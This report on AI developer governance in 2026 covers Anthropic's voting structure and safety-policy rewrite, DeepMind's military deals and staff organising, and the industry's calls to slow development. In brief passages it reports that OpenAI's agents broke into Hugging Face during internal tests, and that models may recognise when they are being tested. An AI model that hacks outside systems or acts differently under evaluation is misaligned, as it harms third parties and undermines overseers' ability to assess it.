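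Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four people can decide most stockholder votes. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as public investors' votes. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the arrangement begins to wind down once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days.

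Amodei and his co-founders therefore have a lot of managerial discretion. Crossland and Hambrick's work on countries associated discretion with dispersed ownership. Anthropic's votes are very concentrated, but its executives have discretion because they hold those votes themselves.

### The promise to pause and its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set security and deployment requirements for each. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to meet a higher standard for protecting it against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models were about to become too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready.

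One exception to the promise, in a version from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without comparable safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks.

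Anthropic's main argument was that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply, because tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one, and it said governments had done less than it had hoped.

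Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a developer with a long lead loses little by pausing. Suppose three developers are within a month of one another, and each finds that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under the 2023 wording, any of them without the right safeguards would have to stop. The 2026 wording requires a pause only from a developer with a significant lead, so none of the three would have to stop, even if they all wanted everyone to. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, warned instead that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

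The disagreement depends largely on whether other developers would react to a pause. If they ignored it, Anthropic would lose its position and the other two models would still come out, as the company argues. But a public halt by a leading developer would be strong evidence that the danger was real, and governments or rivals might act on it, though nobody has tested this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which suggests that rivals sometimes follow. However, a developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, and OpenAI's 2025 framework made its own exception in case a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

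The trust's documented role in the rewrite was advisory. Under the policy's procedure, the board approves changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees had no veto, and Anthropic has not published what they advised. Nor could any investor, customer or regulator stop the board from changing the policy. The old promise therefore constrained Anthropic only weakly, because breaking or withdrawing it would lose the company some confidence among its staff and the public. In 2026 the company accepted that loss.

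No one could have predicted this outcome from the country where Anthropic is based, because the company was American both when it made the promise and when it withdrew the promise. Federal law did not require a pause either time. By 2026, however, the company had closer competitors and needed far more money.

### Gulf money and the next funding round

Twelve days before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, was one of the round's two main leaders, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also helped lead it. No public document shows that an investor asked for the new policy, and Anthropic's argument about competitors doesn't depend on one having asked. The timing alone is weak evidence that investors influenced the change.

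In a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Amodei explained more clearly how such influence could work. He said Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it, but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that investors in the region could supply $100 billion or more, and said staying at the frontier would be much harder without them. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

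An Abu Dhabi state fund had already bought Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had bought about 8% of the company, and in 2024 it sold most of that stake for a reported $884 million (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). The Abu Dhabi fund was the largest buyer. Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia bid, citing national security. Much of FTX's stock had no voting rights, so buying it didn't give the new owners a say in how the company was run.

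In the leaked message, Amodei said he wanted the Gulf funds to have a purely financial stake. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, because that would put powerful hardware within reach of authoritarian governments. But he thought that even an investor with no control could gain "soft power" through the implied promise of money in later rounds. Suppose a fund holds 1% of the shares and has no board seat. It can't order Anthropic to release a model or drop a restriction on surveillance. But if Anthropic hopes the fund will invest $10 billion next year, its executives may avoid decisions that would offend it, even if the fund never asks them to.

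American law helps explain why Gulf funds have no formal say in Anthropic. CFIUS, a federal committee on foreign investment, can review a foreign stake in an advanced-technology company if the investor gains control, a board seat or access to technical secrets, and the president can block the deal. A foreign fund that wants to avoid a review therefore has good reason to accept a passive stake. The law doesn't explain why Anthropic might care what these funds think.

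### Computing contracts

Anthropic's contracts for computing power probably limit it more than any single investor does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that the company made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The November prospectus gives a total of about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and kinds of contract, so the difference between them doesn't show how much Anthropic committed after August.

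Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. Thezvi reproduces a Wall Street Journal account of the prospectus, which lists commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic will also rent chips from smaller suppliers, including the British company Nscale. It has further agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the fees at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

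These payments are fixed, while Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. During a two-month delay to a new model, Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI alone $6.2 billion, whether or not it had a use for the computers. Its existing models would keep earning in the meantime, so the real loss would be the growth the new model would have brought.

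Anthropic can afford that for a while. Its contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, about a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November it raised about $105 billion more for itself. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at $69.8 billion a year, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can pay the remaining $826 billion or so due under the contracts only if revenue grows a great deal or investors supply more money. The contracts therefore leave room for a delay of a few months, but make it risky to stop improving the models for several years.

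Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that investors have bet on speed and so will not let AI companies slow down. That seems too strong for a company with this much cash and investors who can't outvote its founders. Their narrower point, that nobody can take back computing capacity once it is built, is more convincing.

The suppliers have other sources of influence. Marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to IBTimes Australia, and all three companies sell competing models. They could promote their own models or charge more for access to their marketplaces. More suppliers are also becoming shareholders. Alongside the listing, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

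### What the listing disclosed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50.

Securities law requires a listed company to tell investors about anything that could seriously affect their money, including a mission that might reduce profits, but it does not require the company to pursue that mission. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It warns in the filing that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. It also says that holders of Class A shares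 "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

More than 90 pages of the filing describe risks. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company admits new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In a September draft, Anthropic also acknowledged that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". These warnings serve partly to protect Anthropic against later claims that it misled investors, but they are still useful evidence because the company faces legal liability if they are materially false.

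The filing reveals less about how much Anthropic gives up for safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the September draft said safety work competes with computing power and staff for limited funds, but gave no figure for safety work. Anthropic said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during one week in July. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to their stockholders on their public benefit at least every two years, but lets them choose their own measures unless their charters say otherwise.

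On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Unlike the February policy, the statement has no exception for a close race. The prospectus is also more guarded than the statement, and thezvi reads it to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Shareholders would find it hard to sue over the promise, since American courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague to mislead anyone. A false statement about a particular safety test would be easier to challenge.

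The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission, as a listing would at OpenAI. Shareholders can't vote to force the release of a model, but they can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that the public-benefit duty might lead some investors to value the shares less, and a lower price would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new ones. A lower price would also affect employees, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, though many must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Withholding a major model in early 2027 could therefore reduce the value of their shares just before they can sell them, as Altman's dismissal threatened to do at OpenAI.

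## Google DeepMind as a British laboratory inside an American company

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has no mission guardian, although its leaders spent years asking Google for a comparable arrangement. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Both now belong to Alphabet, which is based in California, so the laboratory's home jurisdiction is Britain and its owner's is the United States.

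Whether to restrict military uses of its models has caused more open conflict at DeepMind than any other safety choice. Google dropped its old restrictions in 2025 and agreed to a classified deal with the Pentagon in 2026. The best-organised opposition has come from staff in London, who work under British employment law.

### What a subsidiary's leaders can decide

DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British registered company with its own directors, as its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) shows. It is also a subsidiary wholly owned by the Alphabet group. English law requires its directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and a controlling shareholder can remove directors by an ordinary vote. If DeepMind's directors refused to release a model that Google wanted released, Google could replace them within weeks.

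A subsidiary's leaders decide only what the parent lets them decide, which usually includes research topics, most hiring and the details of testing. The parent normally controls budgets, senior appointments and large contracts. Google also owns the computers that train Gemini and the products through which people use it. In a 2025 comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute described OpenAI's structure at length but recorded DeepMind only as part of Google, a public for-profit company.

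### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders reportedly got a contract around the time of the sale that limited what Google could do with the company. According to 9to5Google's summary of an article in *1843* magazine, this Ethics and Safety Review Agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. Neither company has published the agreement. Even if it was as strong as reported, Google could argue that no model so far counts as AGI, so the board probably couldn't have used the agreement to delay an ordinary Gemini release.

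DeepMind's managers later asked for a separate legal structure and proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofits use. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board can object to a project, but the executives on it work for the company they are supposed to check.

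British law offers suitable legal forms, such as the company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and which many charities use. The obstacle was that DeepMind needed its owner's consent to change its structure, and its owner was also paying for its research. Because DeepMind's founders had already sold the company, they had much less to bargain with than OpenAI's founders, who had set up a nonprofit before bringing in investors.

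Competition then brought DeepMind closer to Google. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports his view that developers had been fairly cautious about releases until ChatGPT became popular with consumers. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group in California, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him far more influence over Google's products, but it also made his laboratory responsible for keeping them competitive.

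In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now runs daily operations and oversees Gemini. On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean said that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that don't purely serve the company's financial interests. By leaving, he gained roughly the independence that DeepMind's managers had failed to negotiate from inside, although Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

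### The change in policy on military uses

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that the company removed this promise from its website in February 2025. Hassabis, who heads the London laboratory, publicly supported the change by co-signing the blog post that introduced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

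The Pentagon deal followed in spring 2026. It makes Google's AI available to the Defense Department for "any lawful use", according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. The terms reportedly exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Now that it has signed, Google can't easily restrict a particular use, even if its executives come to think it's too dangerous.

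Knowing that DeepMind is based in Britain would not have helped anyone predict this policy. It would have helped a little more to know that Google is American, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted similar terms. But Anthropic, also an American company, refused them, and Google had kept the opposite policy for nearly seven years while based in the United States.

### Who decides in London and who in California

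Google has not published how it divides safety decisions between Britain and the United States. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, which suggests that Pichai makes the final decision on releasing a Gemini model. Google negotiates the military contracts and says it checks public-sector deals against its own AI principles and acceptable-use policies. There is no public sign that DeepMind can veto a deal.

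It is less clear whether DeepMind or Google controls testing for dangerous abilities. DeepMind publishes the safety framework for Gemini, and the 2025 version names two DeepMind councils and a Google-wide compliance council among the bodies that may approve the response when a model nears a danger threshold. The framework doesn't specify which body prevails if they disagree. Outsiders couldn't tell from the published rules who would win if DeepMind's safety staff wanted two more months of tests and Google's product managers objected.

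### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had bound some British staff with non-compete clauses. Six months was common for people working on Gemini, and some senior researchers had a year. Some stayed on the payroll until their non-competes ended. British employers also often use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned spends the notice period at home on full pay and can't start another job until it ends. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

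English courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect something like trade secrets, and they rarely accept one longer than a year. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed a three-month limit, but it left office without legislating. Since 2024 California's ban on non-compete clauses has applied wherever the employee signed. A DeepMind researcher moving from London to San Francisco might ask a Californian court to apply that ban while DeepMind asked an English court to enforce the clause. How the ban and English law would interact is largely untested.

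These rules affect safety because staff who can leave easily can punish a decision they think is dangerous. Suppose 40 of the 200 people who train a model object to its release. In San Francisco they could join a competitor the following week, but in London, with year-long clauses, they would keep getting paid while falling a year behind in a field that changes every few months. The executives would still lose them, but the researchers would give up more by leaving, so their threat to leave is less believable. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a leading model. The number has since grown, but losing a few such people can still set a developer back.

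However, people who leave in protest also take their knowledge with them. They can't lawfully take trade secrets, even in California, but they will remember which training methods failed, and that could save a competitor months. If the competitor is less careful, their protest might speed up the more dangerous developer. Departures can also help a more careful developer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate at DeepMind, has moved to Anthropic.

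Departures also do harm when the most worried staff leave first, because fewer people remain to object to the next decision. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger at AI developers. Compared with Californian rules, British rules probably protect DeepMind's methods better but make its staff's threats to leave less effective.

### Speaking out

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She revealed that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, published a similar clause. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By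 3 November Google had removed the post-employment part from contracts for new hires, but not from existing contracts. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that Google was considering amending those too.

The clause was already partly void because, under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a British worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest. But a worker who speaks to a journalist may not learn whether the disclosure was protected until a tribunal rules on it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays Washington Post interviews in which one employee said that an unenforceable clause can still serve "to basically intimidate people".

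The main rules differ in what staff can report and to whom:

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Employees and most other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety | Only under stricter conditions, such as having told the employer first |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | If the authorities fail to act in time, or the public is in imminent danger |
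| California, general labour law | Employees | Breaches of law and unsafe working conditions | Not expressly covered |
| California, SB 53 (its 2025 AI safety law) | Staff at leading developers whose job is managing the risk of critical incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Not covered |

A tester might find that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, in a place where releasing the model would break no law. British law could protect a report of that danger, since it covers threats to health and safety whether or not they are illegal. The EU directive would not, because it covers only breaches of EU law. SB 53 would protect the tester for reporting the danger to the company, California's attorney general or a federal authority, but it probably would not protect a colleague who designs the chatbot's interface.

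British whistleblowing law also protects people who report breaches of foreign law. A researcher in London who reports that Google broke a Californian safety statute can therefore bring a claim in a British tribunal if Google retaliates. A moral objection to a lawful military contract would not be protected on its own, though Liguori's complaint about too little human oversight might count as a warning of danger to life.

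### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff began organising with the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In April 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported. Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote among employees in general, although headlines described the members' vote as one by DeepMind's staff.

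The organisers want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore the 2018 promise and set up an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Some have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the company declined voluntary recognition on 20 May and offered talks through a public mediation body. After the meetings that followed, staff felt that managers weren't taking them seriously, though Google says it acted in good faith. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, says the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration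 Committee, a government body that can order a ballot and make its result binding. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, though Steinhorn gives 1,200.

Steinhorn expects a vote soon and writes that a simple majority of those voting would be enough. Until recently, at least 40% of eligible workers also had to vote "yes", but the Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished that requirement. In a group of 1,000 eligible workers, a vote of 350 to 100 would now pass but would have failed before. The act also gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google has let another union, Prospect, recruit there. At the start of December, Google still recognised no union at DeepMind.

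Even if the union wins recognition, it might not gain a say over the military contracts. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to more. Google's managers rely on this limit, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law restricts unions' influence to matters like working conditions.

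The individual right to refuse work has the best legal prospects of the four demands, because it can be a term of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking a football broadcast to apartheid South Africa. But Lord Denning suggested that a dispute over a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts might have been lawful. Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a lawful dispute, so DeepMind's staff couldn't be sure that argument would succeed.

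So far the two resignations have achieved more than the union drive, at least on contracts, though neither has changed a military contract. Google began to retreat from the lifetime clause nine days after Liguori's interview, whereas seven months of organising had produced meetings and an application. The resignations and the union drive are connected, because Liguori had worked with the organisers before she left, and staff told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made managers more cautious towards the union.

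### Would formal representation help?

A Brookings essay proposes that AI researchers use the leverage their scarcity gives them to demand lasting powers, such as an elected representative on the company's board and a works council, a staff body that management must consult. It argues that technical staff see risks early and have less reason than executives to maximize the share price. This is plausible for DeepMind's organisers but less convincing for staff in general, since OpenAI's employees used the same leverage in 2023 to bring back Altman while many of them had shares to sell. An elected representative would pass on what most staff want, which might be a faster release.

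German law already provides for both works councils and employee seats on supervisory boards. Employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council has real power over working hours and the electronic monitoring of workers, but not over which customers the company serves. Companies with more than 500 employees must also give staff a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The share rises to half above 2,000 employees, though shareholders can normally secure the deciding vote.

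Britain provides much less. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of the workforce (and no fewer than 15 people) can ask for a formal arrangement to inform and consult staff. In a workforce of 1,200, 24 people would be enough. Managers must then listen to staff, but they needn't change their decision. No British law gives employees a seat on the board of a private company like DeepMind.

American companies can put an employee on the board if their shareholders agree, but setting up a works council raises legal problems. Federal labour law forbids employers to create or fund a staff body that deals with them over working conditions. Congress passed this rule in the 1930s to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. A council that discussed only model safety might be lawful.

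For DeepMind, the ownership structure would matter more than any of these rules. If DeepMind were a German company with 1,200 staff, its employees would elect a third of its supervisory board. But German subsidiaries are usually GmbHs, and the owner of a GmbH can still give its managers binding instructions. A staff representative would need a seat on Alphabet's board to vote on military contracts or Gemini releases, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes that elect its members.

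## The 2026 calls to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, employees and chief executives of leading AI developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that no developer could realistically slow down alone. They wanted all the developers to agree to a delay together. Such a delay is hard to arrange because each company has a reason to keep going and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

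### The letter and the essay

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the first signatories. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports 1,224 signatories a day later.

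The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to develop better ones. One such tool might be a way for outsiders to check that a company has halted a training run. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not commit either company to anything. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

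The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September. They urged the developers themselves to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce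 the danger, and he proposed three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators*. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- *Coordination among democracies*. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The limits could cover computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.
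- *Global coordination*. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

A developer can take the first step without anyone else's consent. The other two need rivals or governments to agree.

### Endorsements, commitments and actions

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's internal tests.

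Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to a delay Meta had imposed on its own model.

| Developer | Response in September | Commitment on pacing | Known action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the three steps | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators admitted, with limits; next model's training delayed |
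| OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators admitted, with limits; pauses after its own incidents |
| Google DeepMind | Supported the direction | None known | None known |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | None known | None known |
| Meta | Saw no need for a joint slowdown | None known | Had delayed a Muse model alone |

All five belong to American companies, so their nationality can't explain why Anthropic proposed a slowdown and Meta saw no need for one.

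President Trump refused to help. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Three days later he and six technology companies, including the five in the table, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main terms as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could meet all of these terms without slowing down.

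The promise on evaluators has been only partly kept. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that outside evaluators can usually look and warn but can't stop anything. Evaluators may also lack independence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which would give Accenture a reason to go easy on Anthropic.

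Anthropic has also delayed its next leading model by at least six weeks, moving pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wants the time to better protect the model's trained parameters and improve its alignment, and that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, although in February it had made its promise to pause conditional on its lead over them. The delay is a modest sacrifice for a company that had just raised about $105 billion.

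In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution the company would accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments and independent tests, and he wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligent AI. Either proposal would probably face a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290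 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to get at present. At the start of December, there was no publicly known agreement among developers to limit the pace of development.

### Why a firm that fears catastrophe still races

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays its arrival. A catastrophe harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

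A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that last assumption matters. Two firms are equally likely to win if both race. The winner gains $V$ = $100 billion unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability $p$ = 20% and costs each firm $D$ = $500 billion, whoever causes it. If its rival is racing, a firm with a chance $q$ of winning compares

$$\underbrace{q(1-p)V - pD}_{\text{race}} \quad\text{with}\quad \underbrace{-pD}_{\text{stop}}.$$

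The term $pD$ is on both sides, so it cancels. The firm races no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, because stopping doesn't protect the firm from it. The table shows the firm's expected gain in billions of dollars.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm races** | −60 | −20 |
| **Firm stops** | −100 | 0 |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same cancellation in a more elaborate investment model. One remedy it considers is private liability, which would make unsafe deployment more expensive for the firm responsible.

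In this example, each firm would rather stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped. Evaluators who could confirm that both had stopped might therefore be enough to end the race. But with a prize of $200 billion, a firm that raced alone could expect to gain $60 billion. It would be tempted to race even after its rival had stopped, and only an enforceable rule would prevent it. Whether evaluators would be enough therefore depends on how much developers think they would gain by winning.

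The full model lets firms choose how much risk to run. In equilibrium, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in the way that is best for it given the others' choices. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. Below it, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk, so limiting computing power could increase it.

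A firm can sometimes improve matters by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says this gives firms a partly self-interested motive to support industry-wide rules, which relieve them of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. This could explain why Amodei and Altman warn about a race while spending billions of dollars on it.

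Timing matters in other models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause if their models are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if they are far ahead. A joint slowdown would then be easier to arrange early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes in its literature review that firms find pacing harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities, which is another argument for evaluators. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can also make a firm wait too long, so that it can learn from a rival's experiments.

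None of these models measures how strong the incentive to race really is. Their results depend heavily on how much more the winner gets than everyone else. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned large revenues with AI models of similar ability, so second place has been worth a lot.

### Why competition among customers can increase safety spending

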